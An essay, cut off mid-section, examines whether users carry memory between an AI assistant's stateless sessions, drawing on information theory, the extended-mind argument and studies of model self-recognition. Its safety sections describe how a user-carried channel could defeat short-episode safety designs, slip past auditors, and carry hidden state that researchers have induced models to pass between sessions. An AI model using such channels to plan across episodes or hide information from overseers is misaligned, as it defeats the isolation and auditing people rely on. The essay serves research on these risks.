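# Users as a memory channel between an AI assistant's sessions

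## What a session is and how a person can connect two of them

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. People use it in separate conversations, and the model retains nothing from one to the next. But someone who got a recipe from an assistant on Monday may paste it into a new conversation on Friday, or may have come to believe that the dish needs less salt and ask accordingly. Either way, Monday's output affects Friday's, even though the company that runs the assistant has stored nothing to make this happen. A user-carried channel is a route of this kind, which runs through what a person keeps, remembers or does.

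Whether this channel counts as memory is an open question. One view is that all the continuity is in the person. Another is that text returned to the assistant is memory, no matter who stores it. A third is that the channel matters only if training rewards the assistant for using it.

### Weights, context and session

A language model's output depends on its weights, its context and chance. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. The context is all the text the model receives for the current reply: the provider's instructions, the conversation so far, any attached documents and the newest message. The model uses the weights and context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

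A stateless model's output depends only on its fixed weights, the text it currently receives and random draws. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) represents the model as a function f(p) → a from a prompt p to an answer a, and anything the user wants to carry over from an earlier call must go into the next prompt. The intermediate results of the computation hold information about the conversation, and *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) classes them as a form of "implicit memory", but they typically disappear once the computation ends.

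A conversation also doesn't change the model's weights. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, who says that the company serves its Claude models from tens of thousands of identical servers, which all load the same file, and that the file never changes.

A chat feels continuous because software keeps resending it. Anthropic's developer manual, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full history with every request. (A beta feature lets Anthropic hold the history instead, but it expires five minutes after the last request.) The manual adds that developers can write the earlier assistant messages in that history themselves. The model processes an invented transcript in the same way as a real one.

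A session is one conversation with an assistant, from an empty context to its end. Someone who reopens a chat after a month is continuing the same session, but opening a new chat starts another, even a minute later. Willison has heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to "train" a better bot, and considers the effort wasted because each new chat starts from nothing. That is right for a stateless model, though those people still have the text and can paste it again. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, make the same point about commitments and preferences, which the model will not recall unless the user puts them back into the context.

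### Product memory in late 2026

Few people now use a stateless model on its own, because the main assistants have product memory. The provider stores material from past sessions and puts it into new ones. The model itself stays stateless, and the software adds notes or excerpts from earlier chats to its context. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced an upgrade to ChatGPT's memory in June 2026, with the stated aim of having conversations start "from shared context rather than from scratch".

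According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes and custom instructions, and on some plans also on files and connected apps such as Gmail. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans and saves notes by topic during the chat. 9to5Google (2026) reported that in February 2026 Google began extending Gemini's memory of past chats to free users outside Europe. Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes a wider feature that adds material from Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube for users who connect those services.

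All three have modes that switch memory off, but "off" does not mean the same thing in each:

- ChatGPT's temporary chat never adds to memory. It can still read from memory if the user picks the "Personalized" option, and only "Unpersonalized" shuts out both memories and custom instructions, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Even then OpenAI may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety purposes.
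- Claude's incognito chat neither reads memory nor adds to it. The user's saved preferences and custom styles do still reach the model, as Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* confirms.
- Gemini's temporary chat gives no personalized responses and saves nothing for later ones, according to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*. Turning off Personal Intelligence for a single chat is weaker, because Google may still use that chat to personalize others.

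Google extended the temporary option to the AI Mode of its search engine in November 2026, as Technopolis News reported in *Google adds temporary chats to AI Mode in Search* (2026). None of these settings affects what the user remembers or saves. Anthropic advises people who use incognito chats to save anything important themselves before they close the window.

### Five routes through the person

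The user-carried routes differ mostly in how much of the original wording survives the trip.

- Pasted answers. The person copies an output, whole or in part, into a later session. This is reingestion, the return of a model's earlier output as part of a later input. It also works between companies. In March 2026 Willison quoted the prompt that Anthropic gives to people who are switching to Claude. They paste it into their old assistant, which lists what it has stored about them in one block of text that is easy to copy, and they carry the block across.
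- Saved prompts. The person keeps a request that an assistant wrote or improved, and uses it again with new material.
- Standing instructions drafted by the model. Standing instructions are text placed at the start of every session, such as custom instructions or a project's instruction file. If an assistant drafts them and the person installs them, one output enters every later session without further effort.
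- Beliefs. The person takes something to be true because an assistant wrote it, and the belief shapes later questions.
- Habits of asking. Earlier sessions have taught the person what to ask for, in what words and at what length.

Anyone with transcripts of both sessions can find a pasted answer by matching text, but this can miss a belief the person carried over from the first session, since they may express it in words the assistant never used. One session can influence the next even when the person deliberately starts fresh. Willison describes opening a new chat when a model gets stuck on a programming bug, to wipe away the "rotten context". But a programmer who has just watched one approach fail will probably word the next request differently because of it.

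### The formal picture

Call the output of the first session y1. The person turns what they kept of it into a new prompt x2, and the model returns y2. With the weights fixed, y1 can affect y2 only by way of x2:

y1 → x2 → y2

Here x2 stands for everything the model receives in the second session, standing instructions included. How much can get through? The usual measure is mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the average amount by which learning b reduces one's uncertainty about a. The unit is the bit, and one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. If a and b are independent, the mutual information is zero. For the chain above,

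I(y1; y2) ≤ I(y1; x2)

A reader of the second answer can learn no more about the first answer than the second session's prompt already contained. The model may expand on that prompt or reason from it at length, but it has no other access to the first session.

The proof takes two lines. The information that x2 and y2 jointly carry about y1 splits up in two ways:

I(y1; x2, y2) = I(y1; x2) + I(y1; y2 | x2)

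I(y1; x2, y2) = I(y1; y2) + I(y1; x2 | y2)

The bar means "given". Once x2 is known, the only randomness left in y2 comes from fresh draws that are independent of y1, so the last term of the first line is zero. The last term of the second line cannot be negative. Setting the two lines equal gives the inequality.

Product memory breaks the chain if x2 covers only what the person typed, because the provider's storage is then a second path from y1 to y2. Training a later model on y1 would add a third. In a long session, the person reacts to each reply before writing the next message. The inequality still holds for each reply, provided x2 means the whole context at that point, including the model's earlier replies in that session.

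### Why likeness proves nothing

Two sessions can resemble each other even if nothing from y1 reached x2, so resemblance alone doesn't show that something passed between them. Two strangers who ask Claude the same question will get similar answers because the same weights produced both. One person who opens two sessions also tends to bring the same interests, the same vocabulary and often the same problem to each.

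A person's stable preferences can even make the inequality hold with equality. Suppose half of all users prefer tool A and half prefer tool B, their first question shows which one they prefer, and the assistant always agrees with them. A week later, each user asks for help with the tool they prefer. The first answer and the second prompt now share one bit of information, though the first answer changed nothing. So I(y1; x2) is an upper bound on the dependence between the sessions, but it doesn't measure how much of that dependence the first answer caused.

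A difference between two sessions' answers is also poor evidence that no one connected the sessions. If a person pastes an old answer into a new session and asks for the strongest case against it, the reply will contradict the old answer on every point because it was written in response to that answer.

Carry-over is the change in a later session's output caused by an earlier session's output. To measure it, an experimenter has to replace the earlier output, y1, and see whether the later output, y2, changes. If the person pasted y1 into the later prompt, the experimenter can easily swap the pasted text and run the model again with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If y1 affects the later session through the person's beliefs or habits, the experimenter has to make the swap before the person reads it. The experimenter randomly assigns each person one of two answers, then records what they ask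 and receive in their next session. Because random assignment makes the answer independent of the person's existing leanings, any systematic difference between the two groups is carry-over.

Perrier and Bennett stress two properties of language models that complicate the comparison. The same prompt can give different outputs on different runs, so one changed reply shows little, and the comparison needs many replies under each version of y1. Small changes of wording can also swing the output, so almost any replacement for y1 will have some effect. A sensible control is a paraphrase of y1. If the paraphrase shifts y2 as much as a contrary recommendation does, then the content of the advice did not matter.

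### A worked example

Suppose the treasurer of a small club asks an assistant whether to keep the membership list in a spreadsheet or a database. Both options suit the club equally well, and the assistant recommends each about half the time. This time it writes 300 words in favour of the database. Assume that each word carries ten bits, a round figure that is probably too high for text as predictable as a model's. The treasurer can then bring the answer to a later session in three forms.

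| What returns | Size | Upper limit on information about y1 | Effect on the second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full answer, pasted in for translation into Spanish | 300 words | 3,000 bits | The reply restates the old answer in another language |
| A saved prompt from the end of the answer: "Check each member record below and list every missing field, with one line per member" | 15 words | 150 bits | The prompt fixes the task and the layout, while the records supply the content |
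| The remembered choice: database, not spreadsheet | One of two options | 1 bit | The whole session is about building a database |

In the last row, the treasurer has forgotten all the advice and types only "Help me set up a database for 400 members". The reply covers tables, keys and backups. If the first answer had recommended the spreadsheet, the reply would have covered columns, filters and sharing, and almost every line would have been different. The club may use the result for years. The translation draws on up to 3,000 times as much information but doesn't change how the club keeps its list.

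This is consistent with the inequality. A reader of the second session can infer only which tool the first recommended, and that is one bit no matter how many words the two possible sessions differ by. Mutual information measures how many alternatives a reader can tell apart, regardless of how much they differ or what their consequences are.

The bit can matter even if it arrives unreliably. If the treasurer follows the recommendation only 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks the other tool, the information that gets through falls to about 0.28 bits. Replacing the first answer still moves the chance of a database session from 20 percent to 80 percent, which most people would call a large effect.

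### Why AI safety researchers care

An episode is the stretch of interaction over which a system is meant to optimize results. Some designs for safe AI keep episodes short, such as a single task or conversation, and rely on the system having no stake in what happens afterward, so that it has no reason to give a worse answer now to gain an advantage later. They also rely on each episode starting with no trace of earlier ones, so that the system couldn't carry out a plan across episodes even if it had a reason to.

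Fixed weights and an empty context only partly separate one session from another, because the user can carry information between them. Clearing the context deletes the provider's working copy, but the user keeps another. Limiting how much information the user carries may not help much, since even a single bit can make a difference, as in the treasurer's case. In principle, a short cue could convey more between sessions than between strangers, because the same weights that produced it would also interpret it.

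Users can carry information between sessions without the assistant planning it. Most of what they carry over is presumably advice they remember and act on, which is what people want from an assistant. Whether training gives a system any incentive to exploit this channel is a separate question. The channel is also hard to inspect. An auditor who wants to confirm that two episodes are unconnected can check the provider's storage and search the second transcript for pasted text, but will still miss the connection if a treasurer simply remembers the word "database" from the first.

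## The view that the person, not the assistant, has the continuity

When the treasurer comes back to build the database the assistant recommended, only the treasurer remembers the advice. On the first of the three views, the treasurer therefore has the continuity, and this would be true even if the treasurer had pasted the assistant's whole answer into the new session.

A pocket calculator is in a similar position. Someone may work out 17 × 23, write down 391 and type that number back in the next morning. The first result affects the second sum, but nobody credits the calculator with a memory, because the person kept the number and decided to use it again. Likewise, if the treasurer had found the advice in a manual and typed a sentence of it into a new chat, that sentence would have been one more piece of input, not evidence that the manual had a memory.

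A model treats its own earlier answer, pasted in by the user, the same way it would treat a forgery, so the pasted answer is closer to testimony than to recollection. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who asked a model to finish some code that "you and i were working on earlier" and pasted in the script. When the model described the code in general terms, the user objected that the two of them had been working in Google Colab, an online programming tool, with someone else's code. Pasting the script had given the model the code but not the history of the collaboration, which only the user remembered.

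### The argument from statelessness

In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) develop this into an argument about agency. They discuss language model agents, which are systems that add things like memory and tools to a language model so that it can carry out tasks. They argue that a system counts as an agent only if an observer can tell it apart from its surroundings and recognize it again later. Recognition across separate runs, which they call persistence, is the requirement that matters between sessions.

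A language model on its own passes no state from one call to the next, so an observer has nothing to recognize from earlier calls, and earlier commitments return only if the user puts them back. Any persistence the observer then sees depends on how the user "curates, summarises, or appends prior outputs". If the user drops or rewords a sentence, an earlier decision may disappear or be reversed. Perrier and Bennett apply the same argument to storage run by software, because for the model "memory is just another form of context".

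*LiveMem* (2026), a paper on models that run for long periods, states that once something has dropped out of the context, it can affect later output only if some system brings it, or a version of it, back in. When a user carries information between an assistant's sessions, the user does this job.

The user also counts as the author of any text they bring back to the assistant, at least under the definitions in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026). The paper defines context⁻¹(m) as the set of the model's messages that had message m in their context. If m is an answer the model gave on Monday, every message in the set belongs to Monday's session. When the user pastes that answer into a new session on Friday, it becomes part of a new user message, so the set includes none of Friday's replies. Someone using these sets to trace the effects of a mistake in Monday's answer would therefore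 miss any effects on Friday's session.

Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that a model's weights already store information much as a memory does. They answer that researchers can't yet say exactly where such memories are or what they contain, and that the stored information is unreliable. The objection is simpler to answer for memory between sessions, because training fixed the weights before the earlier session took place, so they contain nothing about it.

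Perrier and Bennett's point about storage is more awkward for the view. If all memory is just context, then ChatGPT's saved notes and a pasted answer both count as context, and statelessness can't be what distinguishes the user-carried channel. They also accept that a corporation persists because of reliable legal practices, so they don't seem to object to continuity that depends on outside support. A defender of the view therefore needs to identify something a person does that a database doesn't. Three candidates are that the person chooses what returns, can doubt or discard it, and decides whether there will be another session.

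### Choosing what returns

People do exercise some choice. In Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), a study of 9,830 Claude conversations, users built on or refined earlier replies in 85.7 percent of them. The share across all conversations is probably lower, because the sample included only those with several exchanges. Surveys also suggest that people check what they use. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7 percent of respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. Passing information on to others was a reason for checking for 52.2 percent of respondents.

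*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which hover and click rates for cited sources stayed below 25 percent on every platform, with a click rate of about 12 percent for ChatGPT. These rates miss some checking, since readers can compare an answer with what they already know without using a link. They still suggest that most answers get little scrutiny.

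Why people check an answer matters more than how often they check. A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". That rule catches errors that look wrong, but it misses plausible errors and recommendations that are slanted but not false. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that trust was the strongest predictor of checking behavior, with people who already trusted chatbots less likely to compare an answer with other sources. These people are presumably also the most likely to reuse an answer.

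Users also seem to scrutinize work less when it looks finished, and documents and code are what people save and bring back to later sessions. About 12 percent of the conversations in Anthropic's sample produced a document, a piece of code or something similar. Users gave more detailed directions in those conversations, but they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Anthropic notes that users may have tested the results elsewhere.

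At the extreme, a person can pass text on with hardly any judgment of their own. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a group of users who relied on the assistant for romantic messages. They asked for "the script", accepted it with little or no change and then asked for the next one. Some people later regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Severe cases of the kinds the researchers looked for occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The researchers could see only single transcripts, so their evidence covers how people use an answer within one session, not what they take to the next.

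### Doubting and discarding it

A person has to remember that an AI wrote an answer to doubt it for that reason. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to come up with ideas for solving problems and to write a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the participants tried to recall where each idea and sentence had come from. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, the odds of naming the idea's source correctly were 95 percent lower than when the person had done both. At those odds, someone who would otherwise be right 19 times out of 20 would be right about half the time. Participants also overestimated their own accuracy. Someone who misremembers an assistant's idea as their own may bring it to a new session, where neither they nor the model will have any reason to treat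 it as a suggestion that still needs checking.

Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied how people revise moral judgments after hearing from a language model. Few people adopted the AI's advice when it was badly justified, according to the summary in *Tailored to you* (2026). But in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), advice swayed people even when it came with no argument. The two findings may be compatible, because a bad argument gives readers something to reject that a bare recommendation doesn't.

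An assistant's suggestions may influence users even when they discard the words. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about social issues while an AI offered slanted autocomplete suggestions. In a survey afterward, their attitudes had moved toward the AI's position, and most of them were unaware of the slant or its influence. Attitudes shifted slightly even among people who used none of the suggested text, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

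### Starting the next session

A stateless model, like a function, does nothing until something calls it, so it can't open a session, remind anyone of its last recommendation or search a person's memory for a detail it lacks. If the person never comes back, no later session continues their earlier ones.

Some commercial assistants no longer fit this description. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working when nobody is chatting with them. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each one has its own cloud computer and browser, and can monitor a user's projects and suggest next steps. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) explains that Dots can also review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations. On December 2 OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, according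 to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). But a Dot depends on OpenAI's software to start the model and carry context forward, so it is a combination of product memory and a scheduler. The argument still holds for an assistant without that software.

Even such an assistant can pass information between sessions through the user. It can end an answer with "Try this for a week and come back with the results", and some people will. It can also ask the user for information from an earlier session. In one of the conversations in *User Misconceptions*, a user referred to an earlier problem as if the model knew about it. The model asked for more detail without saying that it had no memory of the problem, and the user provided it. The user could have refused or misremembered, but the information did get from the old session to the new one at the model's request.

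### The comparison with books and advisers

A defender of this view can grant all of this and reply that it is true of every adviser. Patients follow a doctor they trust without reading the research, and return with questions that the last appointment prompted. Readers pick up an opinion from a book and forget where they got it, but nobody concludes from either case that the doctor or the book has a memory stored in other people.

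Experiments that compare AI with human advisers give this reply some support. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It also affirmed their plans in 87 percent of chats, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and chance could explain these differences. Landes and colleagues found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but they too found AI and human advice equally persuasive in everyday moral dilemmas.

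The donation experiment also suggests that much of the advice came from the person. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it suggested an average of £36.70. The researchers explain that the model accommodated the user's perspective, which is what we would expect if the person has the continuity. This accommodation also limits what the experiment can show about influence, because human advisers suggested £35.90 on average, so the two groups heard much the same recommendation. To measure how much advice influences people, researchers would have to vary what the adviser recommends.

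The reply also leaves some differences unexplained. A book can't respond when a reader quotes it, and a doctor who is misquoted can check their own memory and records. A stateless assistant acts on what the user says it said, with no independent way to check it. If the user has garbled the advice, the next answer may build on the error. The autocomplete experiments also weaken the comparison with books, because the interactive assistant influenced people more than the same suggestions shown as static text.

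A common kind of influence can still be large. People arrange their lives around their doctors' advice, for example. If an assistant had as much influence as a good doctor, its sessions would be far from independent, and a safety plan that relied on their independence would fail.

### What the view predicts

A model would still be stateless if every answer changed what its user did for years, so statelessness doesn't determine how much carries over between sessions. The claim that the continuity belongs to the person is therefore, by itself, consistent with any measurement of carry-over. The predictions come from the stronger claim that the person acts as a filter.

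If that claim is right, one session should have little effect on later ones in ordinary use. If researchers replaced Monday's answer with a different one, most people's Friday sessions should be much the same, because their needs and habits determine what they ask, and a single conversation seldom persuades them of much. Larger effects should appear mainly when someone deliberately brings text from an earlier session into a later one.

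If this view is right, the person should also be able to stop any carry-over. Pasted answers and saved prompts fit this prediction, since the user can leave them out. It is less clear that users can stop beliefs from carrying over. In the autocomplete experiments, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before or after the writing task, and the warnings did not reduce the shift in attitudes. That counts against the prediction if "able to stop" means that a person who knows about an influence can block it. But the researchers measured attitudes soon after the task, and a shift that fades before the next session would not carry over.

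## The view that text which comes back is memory, whoever keeps it

If the treasurer saves the assistant's 300 words about the database and pastes them into a new session, the model receives the same text as it would if the provider had stored them. On the second view, this is enough to count as memory, whether the text was kept in the treasurer's folder or on the provider's server.

Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, defend a version of this view. By implicit memory they mean that a model carries information from one session to another with no storage system built for the purpose. It puts the information into an output and recovers it when that output comes back as input. (*Memory for Large Language Models* uses the same phrase for something else, the intermediate results inside a computation.)

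### The one necessary condition

Implicit memory requires only reingestion, which often happens in ordinary work. A programmer asks an assistant for code, then asks it to tidy the same code in a new session a week later. An email program summarizes a message that the same model drafted. A customer pastes a chatbot's reply into a follow-up complaint. The person who brings the text back need not be the one who first received it, as when a teacher uses an assistant to grade an essay that a student wrote with its help.

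Salem and colleagues cite statements by senior leaders at Microsoft and Google that AI produces or helps produce 20 to 30 percent of their companies' new code. These figures indicate how much AI text users could bring back, but not how often a model gets its own text back, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to quantify overall.

The condition covers pasted answers, saved prompts and standing instructions that an assistant drafted, but it fits beliefs and habits badly. When the treasurer forgets the advice and types only "Help me set up a database for 400 members", at most one word of the old answer comes back. Someone could stretch reingestion to include that word, but then almost anything a person says after learning it from an assistant would count as the assistant's stored text. The treasurer's remembered choice can therefore change a whole session without being memory in this sense.

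### Why it can grow but not shrink

Salem and colleagues point out that implicit memory is append-only, meaning a model can reliably add information to it but not reliably remove it. Suppose the treasurer keeps a list of the club's decisions and has the assistant update it in each session. The first version contains one line, "use a database". The second adds "back up monthly". By the third session the club has changed its mind about backups, so the assistant deletes that line.

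In a fourth session the treasurer pastes in a list with only the database line. This may be the third version, from which the assistant removed the backup line, or the first, which never had one. The model has no way to tell which. If a line is present, someone must have added it, but a missing line may have been removed or never added.

The assistant could write "monthly backups cancelled" instead of deleting the line, but that is another addition, and it won't help if the treasurer brings an older copy. Dates help only a little, because they show which of two copies is newer but not whether a still newer one exists. A provider that keeps a single current copy doesn't have this problem.

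"Reliably add" also needs qualifying, because an addition survives only in copies made after it, and a user may shorten or reword the text before bringing it back. Unlike the model, the user can also delete every copy they hold. So for pasted text, this view agrees with the first one that the person can stop the carry-over, unless colleagues have their own copies.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophical case for counting outside records as memory is older than language models. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga recalls the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers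 argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

Their argument rests on the parity principle, which holds that something outside the head is part of thinking if we would readily call it part of thinking were it to happen inside the head. They also imagine a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street, and the two men's beliefs differ only because their notebooks do.

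Two sessions that run on the same weights but contain different pasted answers resemble Otto and his twin, since only the text (and chance) distinguishes what the model does in each. But this is true of any two prompts, including ones with nothing from an earlier session in them, so the resemblance can't settle the matter. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
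- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he reads there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They regard the first three as crucial and the fourth as arguable.

Writers on AI have applied these conditions both to people who use AI and to AI models themselves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts the person in Otto's place and the AI in the notebook's, and concludes that the AI doesn't meet the conditions because people shouldn't automatically endorse what it tells them. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) puts the model in Otto's place and a software store in the notebook's. *The Library Theorem* (2026) likewise argues that a model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system from the model alone.

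### The user in the notebook's place

Clark and Chalmers do not apply their argument to an AI assistant's user, but they do allow a person to take the notebook's place. They suggest that in a very close couple, one partner's beliefs might serve the other as the notebook serves Otto, and that a favorite waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about their favorite meals. This depends on a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility.

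Users may not meet the constancy condition. Every chat has a user in it, but an assistant usually answers without asking what happened in earlier sessions, whereas Otto rarely acts without his notebook. It is also unclear what would play Otto's role. The same weights serve millions of people, each present for a tiny share of the sessions. A single session has the same user throughout but ends before that user can bring anything back. The best candidate is the series of sessions that one person has with the assistant, and the person is what ties that series together, as the first view claims.

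The comparison fails mainly on availability. Otto can open his notebook whenever he likes, but a stateless assistant has to wait until the user starts a session and chooses to bring text from an earlier one. Otto would be in a similar position if someone else kept the notebook, woke him when it suited them and read out whichever pages they thought relevant. The assistant can ask for an earlier answer, but the user may have lost or misremembered it. Clark and Chalmers accept that there might be a problem if Otto's notebook were often unavailable when he needed it. They would also hesitate to say that someone holds a belief if that person could retrieve it only with a psychotherapist's help.

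A defender of the second view could reply that people can't recall all their memories at will either. Inga may not think of the museum until a friend mentions it. But the friend only reminds her, and Inga recalls the address herself. The user of a stateless assistant has to supply both the reminder and the address.

Endorsement depends on the user too. A model may build on a pasted answer without questioning it, but one sentence asking for the answer's flaws is enough to make the model question it. Otto, by contrast, trusts his notebook automatically. As for past endorsement, the model wrote the answer, but the user chose to keep it and may have edited it since.

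Clark and Chalmers say they would be much less likely to ascribe a standing belief to Otto if he had consulted a guidebook as a one-off. An answer that someone pastes once is more like that guidebook than like Otto's notebook. Standing instructions are closer to the notebook because, once the user has installed them, software delivers the same text at the start of every session, and the assistant doesn't have to wait for the user to supply it. The extended-mind argument therefore works best for the user-carried routes in which the user does the least.

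### Three claims in one word

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends asking where information is stored and who can reuse it, instead of whether a model "remembers me". That helps with storage, but "memory" also runs together three claims about the text:

- Information from an earlier session returns.
- The model recognizes the text as its own.
- The model put the information there in order to find it later.

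Someone who finds an old shopping list in a coat pocket gets the information back and may recognize the handwriting, but they didn't leave it there to be found. A note left on purpose can work even if its reader has forgotten writing it, because "Use the database" means the same thing whoever wrote it.

Information carries over between sessions as long as it comes back to the model. A model that mistakes its own old answer for a colleague's can still follow the advice in it. Recognizing the answer could change how the model uses it, since the model might trust its own work more or treat it as a message from an earlier session.

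### Whether models recognize their own text

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found that models did badly when asked to recognize their own writing. The researchers had ten models write short texts, then asked each model whether it had written each one. Since each model had written a tenth of the texts, always answering "no" would have been right 90 percent of the time. The models averaged 82 percent on texts of about 100 words and 72 percent on texts of about 500. When asked to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right between 10 and 11 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. At least 94 percent of their picks were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40 percent of the texts.

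Some of this may have been reluctance rather than inability. In one case GPT-5 leaned toward "no", reasoning that claiming authorship without certainty was a bad idea. Earlier findings were mixed. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, found that a chat model could reliably tell its own writing from a human's, while the base model it came from could not. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) recounts that they also found a direction in the model's internal activity that they could adjust to make it claim or disclaim a text. A model's answer about authorship is therefore weak evidence of what it can detect.

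The newest models are far better at naming the company behind a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who wrote stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 percent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for almost all of them. But Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. For three older models, it named the exact model 64 percent of the time, probably because its training data contained more of their writing. A new model has had little chance to train on text that people have labeled as its own.

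The models are recognizing a style that Claude models share, and they can mistake another company's text for Claude's. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 attributed to Claude at least 89 percent of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two models from other companies. Desai and colleagues note that this fits reports that those companies trained their models on Claude's outputs. If a user pastes in an answer from Kimi, a Claude model could therefore mistake it for one of Claude's.

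Models also react to their own text when nobody asks about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how widely a model spreads its predictions for the next token as it reads. Llama 3.1 70B, a chat model from Meta, made more confident predictions when reading its own replies than when reading four other models' replies to the same 20 prompts. This held even when the text appeared in the user's turn, where a pasted answer would appear. The version of Llama without chat training showed no such difference. The effect was essentially absent in the smallest models and grew with size. The researchers tested only older models on simple prompts.

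Part of the cause seems to be that a model finds its own text less surprising. That may not help much when someone pastes in an answer without the question that produced it. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) compared a smaller Llama model's news summaries with human ones. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, a measure of surprise scored 99 when the model also had the original prompt, but only 48 when it had the summary alone. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity still scored 99 without the prompt. The activity therefore contains a strong signal, although the classifier may have learned to detect AI writing in general rather than this model's own. The result also doesn't show that the model uses the signal.

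Users often edit what they bring back. In Zhu, Bassman and colleagues' *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, models read their own stories after another model had altered one part, and they located the altered part more often than chance. Their accuracy varied substantially between pairs of models.

Within a session, a model has another way to recognize its own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can compare a reply with traces, in their internal activity, of what they were about to write. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar check when they asked a model whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Those traces are gone once the session ends, so a model in a new session can judge only from the text.

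Even if a model could recognize its own style perfectly, that wouldn't be the same as remembering the earlier session. It might correctly identify the treasurer's pasted answer as its own, but it couldn't tell from the style whether it had written the answer for the treasurer or for a stranger. It would know only what it could learn about that session from the text and the treasurer.

### Writing something in order to find it later

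Salem and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could come to leave information for itself. Someone deliberately creates induced implicit memory through training or prompting. Organic implicit memory would arise without anyone arranging it, if a model began to use its own outputs to store information. They demonstrate that people can induce current models to carry hidden state from one session to another, but they do not claim that organic implicit memory occurs in today's models.

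They do explain why it might appear. When people keep bringing the same document back for revision, a model could revise it better if each version carried some record of earlier decisions. Capable models might learn to include such a record, especially when they have no other memory.

Ordinary transcripts would be poor evidence of this, because text that helps a later session usually helps the reader too. If the assistant ends its advice with a clear summary, the treasurer can keep it for reference and a future session can read it easily. To separate the two purposes, researchers would have to vary whether an output will come back in a later session and check whether the model writes it differently. Even a difference might be innocent. If the treasurer says the notes will go into the next session and the assistant then writes fuller notes, it is doing what the treasurer wants. Salem and colleagues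 propose training simple models on tasks that they can do well only by passing information between sessions, to find the minimal conditions under which the behavior appears.

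## The view that a channel matters only if the assistant is trained to use it

On the third view, a channel between sessions matters only if training ever rewarded the assistant for the effects its answers have on later sessions. If it didn't, information can pass between sessions harmlessly, because nothing has pushed the assistant to choose what gets passed on. The treasurer's 300 words about the database could return to a later session from a folder, a server or the treasurer's own memory, and the route would matter little.

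### The boxed design

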